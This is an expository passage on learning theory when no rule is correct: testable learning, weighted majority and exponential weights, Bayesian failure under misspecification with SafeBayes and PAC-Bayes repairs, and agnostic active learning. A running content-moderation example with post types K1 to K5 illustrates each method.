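The learner can be much faster if its error is allowed to be a constant multiple of L*. For halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) report in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that algorithms can guarantee error O(L*) + ε in time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε. For error L* + ε, they cite lower bounds in which the exponent of the running time grows with 1/ε. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention an algorithm that reduces the multiple to 1 + μ for any fixed μ > 0.

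The size of the multiple matters. On the original platform, a guarantee of 3L* allows an error of 9%, which the rule "never harmful" achieves without any learning. If L* were 0.1%, the same guarantee would be useful.

No constant multiple of L* can be guaranteed efficiently for every population. A guarantee of 10L* would mean an error of at most 10% whenever L* is 1%, but by the theorem of Feldman and colleagues, a learner that returns halfspaces can't efficiently guarantee an error of even 49%. Under Daniely's assumption, the same is true of learners that compete with the best halfspace, whatever kind of rule they return. For conjunctions, the algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren gets faster as the multiple grows, and allowing 8L* divides the exponent in its running time by about four.

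### Exact search on small rule sets

NP-hardness doesn't prevent a company from solving its own, smaller problem exactly. The simplest way is to limit the length of the rules. Only 34,281 conjunctions over 30 features have at most three conditions, and a computer can check them all in moments. This limit may raise L*, but it doesn't on the platform, because "a and not q" is one of the four best conjunctions.

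For longer rules, the company can use integer programming, which finds whole numbers that minimise a sum while satisfying a set of inequalities. Each condition has a 0/1 unknown for whether the rule includes it, and each post has one for whether the rule misclassifies it. The rule misclassifies a harmful post if the post fails any of the rule's conditions, and a harmless post if the post meets all of them.

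The solver first lets a rule include fractions of conditions, which turns the task into an ordinary linear program and gives a lower bound on the error. On the original platform this bound is 2.25%, reached by including a quarter of each of several conditions. The solver then considers rules with and without the condition "a" separately. Every rule with "a" misses the K2 posts, so it has an error of at least 3%. For rules without "a", the fractional bound is also 3%. Since "a and not q" achieves 3%, the solver has proved that no conjunction does better, without trying all 82.

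In the worst case, the number of such splits grows exponentially. If the company stops the solver early, it still has the best rule found so far and a lower bound on the smallest training error. Suppose the rule's training error is 3.4% and the lower bound is 3.0%. The rule's guarantee is then at most 0.4 percentage points worse than the guarantee for ERM. If the company uses 3.0% in place of the true minimum in the test for misfit, the test's lower bound on L* remains valid.

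### Testing the assumption before giving the guarantee

The guarantee for low-degree polynomial regression relies on an assumption about the population and may fail if that assumption is false. Testing the assumption directly is usually infeasible. Checking that n yes/no features are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, or about a quadrillion for 100 features, and no finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian.

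Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed testable learning, which checks only what the learner needs. The algorithm either returns a classifier or declines, and it must satisfy two requirements with high probability:

- If it returns a classifier, the true error is at most L* + ε, whatever the population.
- If the population satisfies the assumption, it does not decline.

Conjunctions over 30 features show how this can work. The regression needed uniform features only to ensure that long lists of conditions rarely hold. The company can check this on unlabelled posts by testing whether each of the 38 million lists of exactly six conditions holds for at most 2% of the posts. Any longer list contains one of these, so it can't hold more often than the shorter list does. If the data pass, the regression's guarantee is valid with an ε of about 2 points, even if the features are far from uniform in other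 ways.

Data like the platform's would fail. Four-fifths of its posts have none of the recorded features, so with 30 equally rare features, a list of six "not" conditions would hold for most posts. The company would learn that this guarantee isn't available, and it would not get a rule.

For halfspaces, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan compare averages of products of a few features with their values under a Gaussian distribution, and prove that low-degree polynomials still approximate halfspaces when these averages nearly match. For other classes, they prove that testing makes learning far slower. These are the running times, again without constants and logarithms in the exponents; the halfspace figure with a test includes a later improvement:

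| Class | Assumed population | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | n^(1/ε²) | n^(1/ε²) |
| Convex sets (regions without dents or holes) | Gaussian | n^(√n/ε⁴) | at least 2^n |
| Monotone rules (adding a feature never makes a post harmless) | uniform | 2^(√n/ε²) | at least 2^n |

Recent work has extended the method and found more of its limits. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, studied testable learners that may request the label of any post, including invented ones. Such requests speed up some learners that trust the assumption without testing it, but a testable learner that uses them can't be much faster than the best ordinary agnostic learner that uses random examples from the same population. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) widens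 the assumption by sketching testable learners for sub-Gaussian data, whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's.

Earlier testable learners returned polynomials. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives proper ones, which return a halfspace or decision tree, if the learner may query labels. From random examples alone, it guarantees error of at most 3L* + ε. The learner first finds an improper classifier with error close to L*. The best rule in the class differs from that classifier on at most about 2L* of posts, so the learner can look for a rule in the class that is equally close to it, which adds up to 2L* to the error. A company that wants a readable rule from random examples alone therefore faces the same factor of three that makes the guarantee worthless on the original platform.

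Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, applied the same principle to checking whether a halfspace fits at all. Their tester may accept, reject or report that the population isn't the expected one, and an acceptance or rejection must be trustworthy on any population. For a Gaussian, it needs on the order of n^(2/3) label queries, while a tester that assumes nothing needs roughly n. Without queries, any such tester needs at least on the order of n^(2/3) random examples, whereas √n are enough, up to logarithms, when the population is known to be a standard Gaussian. Chen and colleagues show that this saving disappears even for Gaussians whose spread differs slightly from one direction to another.

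## Weighting rules instead of discarding them

Elimination discards a rule after one mistake, and ERM picks a single rule at the end. A learner can also keep all 82 conjunctions, let them vote on each post, and give less weight to those that have made more mistakes. The guarantees for such votes hold even if no rule is correct and the posts don't come from a fixed population. The method closely resembles Bayesian inference, which can fail badly when its model is misspecified.

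### A majority vote of the surviving rules

The simplest voting method is the Halving algorithm, which *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) connects to 1972 work by Barzdin and Freivalds. Posts arrive one at a time. The learner labels each post by a majority vote of the rules in the version space, sees the moderators' label, and discards the rules that were wrong.

The lecture notes *Online Learning* prove a limit on the vote's mistakes when one rule is perfect. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong and are discarded, so after M mistakes at most N/2^M of the N rules are left. The perfect rule is never discarded, so M can't exceed log₂ N. With 82 rules, the vote makes at most 6 mistakes, however many posts arrive and in whatever order.

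Without a perfect rule, there is no such limit. Suppose the platform's first three posts are a K5, a K1 and a K2. The learner discards the 16 rules that flag the K5 post. Only 12 of the other 66 flag the K1 post, so the vote is wrong and the learner keeps only those 12. None of them flags the K2 post, so the vote is wrong again and no rule is left to vote on the fourth post.

### Reducing a rule's weight

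Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm starts every rule with a weight of 1 and predicts the label with more total weight behind it. When the prediction is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of each rule that was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the Halving algorithm, while any larger β leaves every rule with a positive weight.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. At each mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong label, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. A rule that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least β^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Comparing the two gives

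M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

If the best conjunction errs on 300 of 10,000 posts, this bound allows 738 mistakes for β = 1/2 and 677 for β = 0.8, which is close to the best choice of β. No β brings the factor in front of m below 2. No other deterministic learner can guarantee a smaller factor either, because an opponent who knows its prediction can always choose the opposite label. The learner is then wrong every time, while at least one of the rules "always harmful" and "never harmful" is wrong at most half the time.

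Randomizing the prediction removes the factor of 2. In the exponential weights algorithm, a rule with k mistakes has weight e^(−ηk), where η is a learning rate that the user chooses. For each post, the learner draws a rule with probability proportional to its weight, uses that rule's label, and then updates the weights.

Let p be the share of the weight on rules that mislabel the current post, which is also the probability that the learner mislabels it. The update multiplies the total weight by 1 − p + pe^(−η), which is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). After T posts the total is therefore at most N e^(−ηM + Tη²/8), where M is now the sum of the p's, or the expected number of mistakes. The total is still at least e^(−ηm), the weight of the best rule. Taking logarithms gives

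M ≤ m + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals m + √(T ln N/2). For 82 rules and 10,000 posts, η is 0.059 and the last term is 148. If the best rule makes 300 mistakes, the learner makes at most 448 in expectation.

Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best rule makes. *Online learning* (Blum and Sharma, 2025) introduces mistake and regret bounds as an answer to what can still be said without any assumptions about the data.

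Some extra knowledge tightens the bound. The four best conjunctions make the same mistakes on this platform, so their combined weight is four times that of any one of them, and a suitable η lowers the bound from 448 to 423. If the company can guess that the best rule will err about 300 times, setting η to 0.17 and using a sharper version of the proof lowers it to 354.

The bound grows slowly with the number of rules. For the 206 trillion conjunctions over 30 features, the regret over 10,000 posts is at most 406. But the learner would have to update 206 trillion weights after every post. Littlestone and Warmuth acknowledge that many classes are too large to use their algorithm this way.

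### What the mistake bound leaves open

The figure of 448 is an expectation over the learner's random draws. With 95% probability the actual number of mistakes is at most about 571. An opponent who chooses the posts and labels may know all the weights, but not which rule the learner is about to draw.

The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Suppose that among the 10,000 posts, all 300 that disclose an address come at the end, as part of a harassment campaign. By then every rule that would flag them has made at least 600 mistakes, on K1 posts or on harmless ones, while the four best conjunctions have made none. The learner lets nearly all 300 through in a row, and its total number of mistakes still stays within the bound.

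Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant that keeps every weight above a floor, so a rule that did badly earlier can recover quickly. If the posts are divided into stretches, the learner's total mistakes are at most a constant times the sum, over all stretches, of the best rule's mistakes in that stretch plus ln N. For the harassment campaign, this bound compares the learner with one that switches to the rule "d" when the campaign begins.

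If the posts do come at random from one population, the regret bound also limits the true error. Suppose the company stops at a random point in the 10,000 posts and draws a rule at random according to the weights at that point. The rule's expected true error is at most L* plus 148/10,000, a total of about 4.5%.

### Bayesian weighting

A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each model of how the labels arise. The likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the observed labels. Multiplying each model's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so the results add up to 1, gives the posterior.

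A conjunction assigns no probabilities, so it must first be turned into a probabilistic model. The usual way is to assume that the moderators' label differs from the rule's with the same probability θ for every post. Each mistake then multiplies a rule's weight by θ/(1 − θ) relative to a rule that was right. With θ fixed, this is the exponential weights update with η = ln((1 − θ)/θ).

If the company assumes the true θ of 3%, η is 3.48. An η of 0.059 corresponds to a θ of 48.5%, so the worst-case learner treats labels almost like coin tosses. The table compares the two values of η after 1,000 posts in the platform's usual proportions, with all weights relative to the best rule's.

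| Rule | Mistakes | Weight, η = 0.059 | Weight, η = 3.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v and a and not q | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 60 | 0.17 | about 10^−45 |
| v and a | 70 | 0.09 | about 10^−60 |
| never harmful | 90 | 0.03 | about 10^−91 |

On random posts from this platform, the larger η is better because the learner settles on the best rules sooner, but it is risky on other sequences. For example, if the pool contains only the two rules "v and a and not q" and "d", and K1 and K2 posts alternate, starting with K1, each rule is wrong on half of the posts. With an η of 3.48, a learner that has just seen "d" fail relies almost entirely on the other rule, which fails next, and its error rate is about 73%. With an η of 0.059, the error rate is 51%.

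If no model is correct, the posterior usually concentrates on the model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution P* and a model P, this is the average, over posts and labels drawn from P*, of

ln(P*(label | post) / P(label | post)).

It is zero only if the model gives the right probabilities. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence, so the closest model isn't always the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

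For models with a single error rate θ, the two goals coincide. Grünwald and Langford show in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the closest model combines the rule with the lowest true error and a θ equal to that error. On the platform, a Bayesian therefore ends up with the four best conjunctions and a θ of 3%.

For other models they can differ widely. In the earlier example of a platform that records only the number of violent words, a few song lyrics caused minimizing the hinge loss to produce a rule that flags nothing. Logistic regression fails there too. It gives a post with x violent words a harm probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx − b)). The values of w and b closest in KL divergence give ordinary posts a probability of about 9%, threats slightly more, and lyrics 41%. All are below one half, so the classifier flags nothing and has an error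 of 9%, compared with 1% for the best linear rule.

### A Bayesian vote that stays worse than the best rule

Grünwald and Langford prove that Bayesian prediction can do worse than the best rule forever, even with the single-θ models, for which the closest model is also the most accurate. Their construction has one good rule and an infinite list of bad ones. The label is a fair coin toss, and each rule uses its own yes/no feature. For example, the good rule might err on a random 20% of posts and each bad rule on 35%.

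The bad rules make mistakes only on "hard" posts, which make up 70% of all posts. On a hard post, each bad rule is right with probability one half, independently of the others.

In a sample of 1,000 posts, about 700 are hard. A given bad rule fits all of the hard posts with probability 2^−700, so among the first 2^700 or so bad rules, one probably fits the whole sample. The prior falls only slightly faster than 1/k along the list, so this rule has a prior of roughly 2^−700. It makes no mistakes, so its likelihood is close to 1. The good rule has a substantial prior, but its 200 mistakes reduce its likelihood to about 2^−722. Ignoring smaller factors, the bad rule's posterior is about 2^22 (four million) times the good rule's.

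More data make this worse. The bad rule soon fails on new hard posts, but by then another rule further down the list fits all the data so far. That rule's advantage over the good rule grows exponentially with the sample size, even if the prior gives the good rule 99% of the weight. Grünwald and Langford make a full Bayesian vote fail too by having the bad rules err on slightly more than half of the hard posts, so that averaging many of them doesn't cancel their mistakes.

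In general, if the best rule has error μ, the method works for any bad error rate below H(μ)/2, where

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ).

The largest gap is 16 percentage points, at μ = 20%. The long-run average error provably can't exceed H(μ), because each Bayesian mistake adds at least one bit of log-loss, while the good rule's log-loss averages about H(μ) bits per post. When the best rule has an error of 3%, constructions of this kind can keep Bayesian prediction's error as high as 9.7%, and its long-run average can't exceed 19.4% on any problem.

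The failure requires a class of infinite VC dimension, so the 82 conjunctions are safe. The failure also depends on the prior. If the prior falls like 1/k^d, the argument only covers bad error rates below H(μ)/(2d). Grünwald and Langford also concede that Bayesians rarely convert yes/no classifiers into models in this way. For decision trees, Bayesians usually allow a separate error rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but needs a much larger set of models.

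Bayesians may also object that their method was never meant for wrong models. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it with wrong models all the time, because they seldom know how the noise arises. The result is harder to dismiss in a variant of the construction where the good rule is the best possible classifier and the only false assumption is that its errors are equally likely on every post. That assumption fails whenever moderators disagree more about some kinds of post than others.

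A small change to the learner prevents the failure. It chooses the rule with the lowest value of

training error + √((ln(1/prior) + ln n) / (2n)).

In the example, the bad rule has zero training error, but its tiny prior adds 49 percentage points to its score. The good rule scores only 20% plus a small amount, so the learner picks it. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for any population and any prior that gives every rule some weight, this learner's true error approaches that of the best rule.

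### A regression with uneven noise

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in the ordinary statistical task of predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each data point had 50 inputs. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. The learner averaged over 51 Bayesian models, which used none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. All assumed the noise had the same variance for every data point.

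In the misspecified version, about half of the points, chosen by coin toss, were "easy" ones whose inputs and outcome were all exactly zero. The other points had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance stayed at 1/40. The best model was still the one with the first four inputs and the right weights. Its only false assumption was that the noise variance was the same at every point, and the easy points lay exactly where it predicted.

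Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. When the noise was even, as the model assumed, Bayesian averaging worked very well. When it was uneven, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, the predictions were poor, and the learner underestimated its error. It recovered only at large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. With even noise, the extra inputs did no harm.

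This happens because a mixture of models can behave unlike any of its members. On the platform, for example, an equal vote of "v and a and not q", "d" and "always harmful" labels every post correctly, though each rule alone mislabels some. In the regression, complicated models agree at the easy points but disagree elsewhere, so their mixture gives a narrow range of predictions at the easy points and a wide range elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single model can.

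The posterior depends on how good the probabilities are, so these models keep their weight even though their average predicts the outcome badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 data points, the mixture had outscored the best single model by a margin that would have had probability below e^−30 if the prior and models had been right.

Grünwald and van Ommen chose the example to be difficult and don't prove that the failure would last forever with unlimited inputs. The failure was smaller but persisted when they moved the easy points and gave them a little noise. The longer first version of their paper, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), also reports serious problems with standard alternatives to Bayesian averaging, namely cross-validation and two common criteria for choosing a model, AIC and BIC.

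### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their repair is generalized Bayes, which weights each model by

prior × likelihood^η.

Raising the likelihood to a power of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged however much data arrives. With a power between 0 and 1, each observation counts for less than it does in ordinary Bayes.

To see why this helps, compare a model with the best one by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the next label. If the best model were true, the average of this ratio could not exceed 1. On the platform, with θ at 3%, the average ratio of "d" to the best conjunction is

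0.06 × (3/97) + 0.03 × (97/3) + 0.91 = 1.88.

Raising the factor of 3/97 to the power 0.2 gives about one half, and the average becomes 0.06 × ½ + 0.03 × 2 + 0.91 = 1.00. The first term comes from K1 posts, the second from K2 posts, and the third from posts on which the two rules agree.

Once the power is low enough for every model to pass this test, generalized Bayes is equivalent to ordinary Bayes on a modified set of models, one of which is exactly true, so the usual convergence theorems apply. A power lower than necessary only slows learning. The class of 82 conjunctions doesn't need a reduced power, since ordinary Bayes finds the best conjunction anyway, but a very large class may need one.

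The right power depends on the unknown population, so the learner has to estimate it. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, which tries 25 powers from 1 down to 1/256. For each power, it predicts every outcome in order from the earlier ones and adds up the average log-loss of a single model drawn from the weighted models. It then picks the power with the lowest total. Scoring the mixture instead would reward hypercompression and lead back to a power close to 1.

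SafeBayes needed about twice as many points in the misspecified regression as in the correctly specified one to reach the same error, as expected when half of the points carry little information. With even noise, it was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a simpler version of the experiment with 100 points, it chose a power of about 0.4. A power well below 1 is also a sign that the model is wrong.

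Theory supports SafeBayes only in part. A 2012 theorem by Grünwald, summarised in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* to the 2017 article, shows that the weights concentrate on the closest model if two conditions hold. The first is that the prior puts enough weight near that model, and the second is that the ratio of the probabilities any two models give to the same outcome has a fixed upper limit. Regression with normally distributed noise violates the second condition.

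The theorem also requires the learner to average the weights from all stages of the data instead of using the final ones. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that only the proof needs this averaging. The optimal agnostic learner of Mathiasen and colleagues relies on a similar average. Another drawback is that SafeBayes may choose a different power if the same data come in a different order.

No choice of power can fix a model whose closest member is a poor classifier. In the song-lyrics example, generalized logistic regression still converges to a classifier that flags nothing. For such cases, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest replacing the likelihood with the loss the user cares about. If that loss is the number of mistakes, the weights become prior × e^(−η × mistakes), which is again exponential weights, now with a prior.

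### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds give a guarantee for such weights that doesn't depend on any model being true. David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s, and Grünwald and Langford describe his method as a modification of Bayesian inference that provably works for classification. The company fixes a prior P over the rules before it sees the data. It may then choose any weighting Q, by any method. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

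true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The errors of Q are the average errors of rules drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and measures how far Q has moved from the prior P.

The first step of the proof bounds, for each rule, the exponential of 2n times the squared gap between its training error and its true error. The expected value of this quantity over samples is at most 2√n, whatever the labels are. Since P doesn't depend on the sample, the same holds for the average over P, so with probability at least 1 − δ that average is at most 2√n/δ. The second step uses a general inequality to extend the result from P to any Q, which adds a KL(Q‖P) term to the bound. As in the Hoeffding argument for ERM, the posts must be independent draws from one population.

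Suppose the company has 10,000 labels, a prior that treats all 82 rules equally, and a Q that spreads its weight evenly over the four best. KL(Q‖P) is then ln(82/4), or about 3.0. With a training error of 3% and 95% confidence, the bound on true error is 5.4%. A sharper version of the bound, with the same form as the sharper test for misfit, gives 3.9%.

For so few rules, counting them works about as well. The Hoeffding argument bounds the true error of a single conjunction at 4.9%. PAC-Bayes is more useful for classes such as halfspaces, which contain infinitely many rules. Q can spread over a region of good halfspaces, and KL(Q‖P) stays small if the prior gave that region a reasonable fraction of its weight.

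The company can also use the bound to choose the weights. For a fixed η, the Q that minimises η × (average number of mistakes) + KL(Q‖P) gives each rule a weight proportional to its prior weight × e^(−η × its number of mistakes). The company can try several values of η and keep the one with the best bound, because the bound holds for every Q at once.

The guarantee applies to a rule drawn at random for each post, which a moderation team may find hard to defend to users. A weighted majority vote gives a post the same label every time. Whenever the vote is wrong, rules with at least half the weight are wrong too, so its true error is at most twice that of the random draw. In the example, doubling raises the sharper bound from 3.9% to 7.8%, although the four best conjunctions agree on every post and the vote is no worse than any one of them.

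## Using disagreement among rules to choose labels and to abstain

Every learner described so far takes labels for a random sample of posts and then labels every new post. Once the rules still under consideration agree about most posts, a company can collect fewer labels and leave some new posts unlabeled. If all the remaining rules label a post the same way, its true label can't help the learner choose among them. An active learner therefore asks the moderators only about posts in the disagreement region, where at least two of the remaining rules give different labels. A selective classifier abstains on those posts.

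Both uses assume that a label is right when all the rules agree on it, which is certain only if the class contains a correct rule. Otherwise, the active learner may never request labels for the posts it gets wrong, and the selective classifier may mislabel those posts instead of abstaining.

### Asking only about disputed posts

Active learning is meant for problems where unlabelled posts are easy to collect but labels are hard to get. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, traces the general-purpose methods back to an algorithm now known as CAL, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. CAL takes unlabelled posts in random order. If the remaining rules disagree about a post, CAL requests the label and discards every rule that gets it wrong. Otherwise it skips the post. Hanneke calls this the least we could expect of an active learner, since it avoids requesting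 labels it could infer but doesn't search for informative posts.

Even this can save many label requests. Suppose the software gives each post a score, and each rule flags the posts above some cutoff. If one cutoff is correct, a learner could sort 1,000 posts by score, repeatedly ask about the middle post of those still in doubt, and settle all 1,000 labels with 10 requests. CAL takes the posts in the order they arrive and needs about 14 requests on average. The m-th post is in dispute only if it lies closer to the correct cutoff than every earlier post on its side, and the probability of that is at most 2/m. For cutoff rules in general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) chosen ones.

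The saving in labels depends on the class of rules. Suppose each rule instead flags the scores inside some interval, and the correct interval covers 1% of posts. CAL must then request labels for almost every post until it finds a harmful one, which takes about 100 labels, because until then some surviving rule flags a small interval around almost any new post.

Hanneke measures this difference with the disagreement coefficient, θ. He takes all the rules that differ from a given rule on at most a share r of posts, finds the share of posts on which at least two of them disagree, and divides it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, θ is 2 for cutoffs, because the cutoffs within r of a given cutoff disagree on a share 2r of the posts. For an interval of width w, it is the larger of 1/w and 4. For halfspaces through the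 origin, with posts spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, it is between about 0.8√d and 3.1√d.

On the platform, θ for the best conjunction is 17/7, or about 2.4. The rules within 7 percentage points of it include "never harmful", "v and a" and "v and not q". The rules in this group disagree with one another on K1, K3 and K4 posts, which make up 17% of the total.

If some rule in the class is correct, Hanneke proves that after n label requests, with probability at least 1 − δ, CAL's rule has a true error of at most

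2 exp(−n / (12θ(d ln(22θ) + ln(3n/δ)))).

The proof shows that each batch of requested labels at least halves the probability of the disagreement region. Let P be its current probability. The next batch contains roughly θd labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, and is a random sample from the region. By the usual bound, every rule that survives the batch therefore errs on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region. The target also survives, so a surviving rule can differ from it only inside the region, and hence on at most P/(2θ) of all posts. By the definition of θ, the region where rules that close to the target disagree with one another has probability at most P/2.

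The constants in the bound for active learning are large. If "v and a and not q" were the target, the bound would require about 3,800 labels for an error of 2%, ten times as many as the bound for random labels. Active learning has the smaller bound below an error of about 0.1%, and at 0.01% it requires about 8,400 labels, compared with 74,000 for random labels.

### How CAL misses a kind of post on the platform

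The halving argument fails if the target isn't among the rules. The surviving rules may then all be wrong about a post outside the disagreement region, and CAL doesn't collect labels for posts there.

Once only the four best conjunctions remain, they agree on every kind of post on the platform. CAL then makes no more requests, no matter how many posts the company gives it, and labels every disclosed address harmless.

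That is the better of the two likely outcomes. The first post is usually a K5, and its label removes every rule that flags posts with no features. Of the remaining rules, those that flag K1 require "v" or "a", and those that flag K2 require "d", so no rule flags both. The result then depends on the first harmful post. Two times out of three it is a K1, and CAL ends with the best conjunctions. About one time in three it is a K2, and CAL ends with "d" and its variants, which have a true error of 6%, and never requests a label for a threat. With probability 0.4%, a K1 and a K2 both come before any K4 or K5, and CAL ends with "not q", which has an error of 87%.

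CAL requests at most four labels on this platform, so unlike ERM it gains nothing from a larger label budget. It also never requests the label that would empty the version space, which removes the easiest way to detect a weak rule language.

A simple precaution is to have moderators label a random sample of posts, including posts on which the rules agree. A sample of about 100 would probably include a K2 post.

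### Removing a rule only when another is provably better

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford fixed CAL in 2006 with an algorithm called A², for "agnostic active". A² samples posts from the disagreement region and uses their labels to compute a confidence interval for each rule's error in that region. It removes a rule only if the lower end of that rule's interval is above the upper end of some other rule's interval. When the disagreement region has halved, A² starts a new sample from the smaller region.

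This comparison works even if no rule is correct. The remaining rules all give the same labels outside the region, so they make the same mistakes there, and whichever does best inside the region does best overall. With high probability, A² therefore never removes the best rule in the class.

On the platform, every rule that flags K5 posts has an error of at least 86%, and no other rule has an error above 16%. A few dozen labels are enough to eliminate the rules that flag K5 posts. The remaining rules disagree only about K1 to K4 posts, which make up 20% of the platform. Errors are five times as frequent among these posts as on the platform as a whole. The best conjunction misclassifies 15% of them, and "d" misclassifies about 30%. By the bound for ERM with an L* of 3%, 2,900 random labels were enough for an excess error of 2 points. For K1 to K4 posts alone, the same calculation, with an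 L* of 15% and an excess error of 10 points, gives about 580 labels. The software still has to read about 2,900 posts to find them. A² uses looser confidence intervals than this calculation, so it would need more labels.

While "d" is still a candidate, 15% of the labels A² requests are for K2 posts, so a reviewer can see that the best conjunction gets those posts wrong. Once A² has removed "d" and the other rules that flag K2 posts, it requests no more labels for those posts.

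A later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni requests fewer labels when θ is large. When the evidence clearly favours one label for a post, the algorithm fills in that label without asking and requires every later rule to agree with it. Hanneke points out that this is the label the best rule would give, rather than the post's true label. On the platform, the algorithm would eventually fill in "harmless" for each new K2 post and treat that label as settled.

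Leaving out constants and logarithms, this algorithm's excess error after n labels is at most

L*√(θd/n) + d exp(−√(n/(θd))).

When the target excess error ε is larger than L*, the exponential term matters most, and learning takes nearly as few labels as in the realizable case. For smaller ε, the number of labels grows like θdL*²/ε², compared with dL*/ε² when the points to label are drawn at random. Choosing which points to label therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/(θL*), which is 14 on the platform. Halving the excess error still takes four times as many labels, as it does for ERM.

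### Noise-free labels that still cost 1/ε²

Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that a better algorithm can't remove the 1/ε² in general. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) restates the result. One reason is noise, because when labels are like tosses of a slightly biased coin, an active learner can't choose a more informative toss. Kääriäinen also showed that misspecification alone can make the 1/ε² unavoidable, even if moderators never make a mistake.

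For that result the class needs only two rules that agree on at least one input and disagree on infinitely many. Suppose they give opposite labels to 6% of posts and are both right on the other 94%. No disputed post appears twice, and one rule is right on 51% of them and the other on 49%, with no pattern the learner could know. Each post has one correct label, but neither rule is always right, so the target is outside the class.

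The learner can restrict its requests to the disputed posts, but within them it is like a pollster who may choose whom to call and knows nothing that predicts anybody's vote. As with the biased coin, it needs about 6,800 labels. Random labels would take about 113,000, because only 6% would fall on disputed posts. In general, Kääriäinen's lower bound is on the order of

(L*/ε)² ln(1/δ)

labels, which matches the upper bound for the Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni algorithm in its dependence on L* and ε. Kääriäinen concluded that exponential savings "should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

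### When choosing labels still helps

The lower bound requires an unlimited supply of different disputed posts. On the platform, the software distinguishes only five kinds of post, and moderators always give posts of the same kind the same label. On the altered platform, where K1 posts barely outnumber K2 posts, ERM needed about 320,000 labels to choose between "v and a and not q" and "d". If the labels are known to be consistent, an active learner can request labels for one K1 post and one K2 post, then count how often each kind occurs among 320,000 unlabelled posts.

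Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove a theorem based on this idea. They assume that on every input, one label is more likely than the other by at least a known margin, but they allow the best classifier to lie outside the class. On the order of log²(1/ε) labels are then enough if θ is bounded and the class has a finite diameter, which limits how many inputs two rules can differ on.

A class needs both a finite star number and a finite diameter to get such savings on every population with this kind of noise. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) define the star number as the size of the largest set of inputs for which some central rule has, for each input, a neighbour that differs from it on that input and on no other in the set. They show that nearly every earlier measure of the difficulty of active learning, including θ, equals the star number in the worst case. For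 conjunctions, the central rule can be "never harmful", and each combination of features has a neighbour that flags only that combination. With four features, the star number and the diameter are both 16. With 30, both are about a billion, so the theorem applies but doesn't help in practice. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy acknowledge that both numbers are infinite for many natural classes.

Other results assume that noise is limited and that the class contains the best classifier. Hanneke and Yang prove that, under Tsybakov's noise condition, choosing which inputs to label beats labeling random ones for large samples. This holds for any class of finite VC dimension, except at the extreme values of the noise parameters. Their learner requests the label of the same input several times, but estimates how noisy those labels are so that it doesn't use up its label budget on inputs whose labels are nearly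 random.

The Bernstein condition can replace the assumption that the class contains a correct rule, but as with ERM, a company can't easily check whether the condition holds with a small constant.

### Abstaining when a rule is correct

A learner can also use disagreement to decide when to abstain. If the class contains the target, a selective classifier that predicts only where the whole version space agrees never makes a mistake. We then only need to prove that it doesn't abstain too often.

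*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to a stream in which an opponent may plant any number of correctly labelled posts. The learner doesn't know which posts are planted. It is penalised for every wrong label and for every abstention on a genuine post, but not for abstaining on a planted one. If it knows the population of genuine posts, its total penalty over T posts is on the order of d² log T. Without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues achieved about √T for classes of VC dimension 1.

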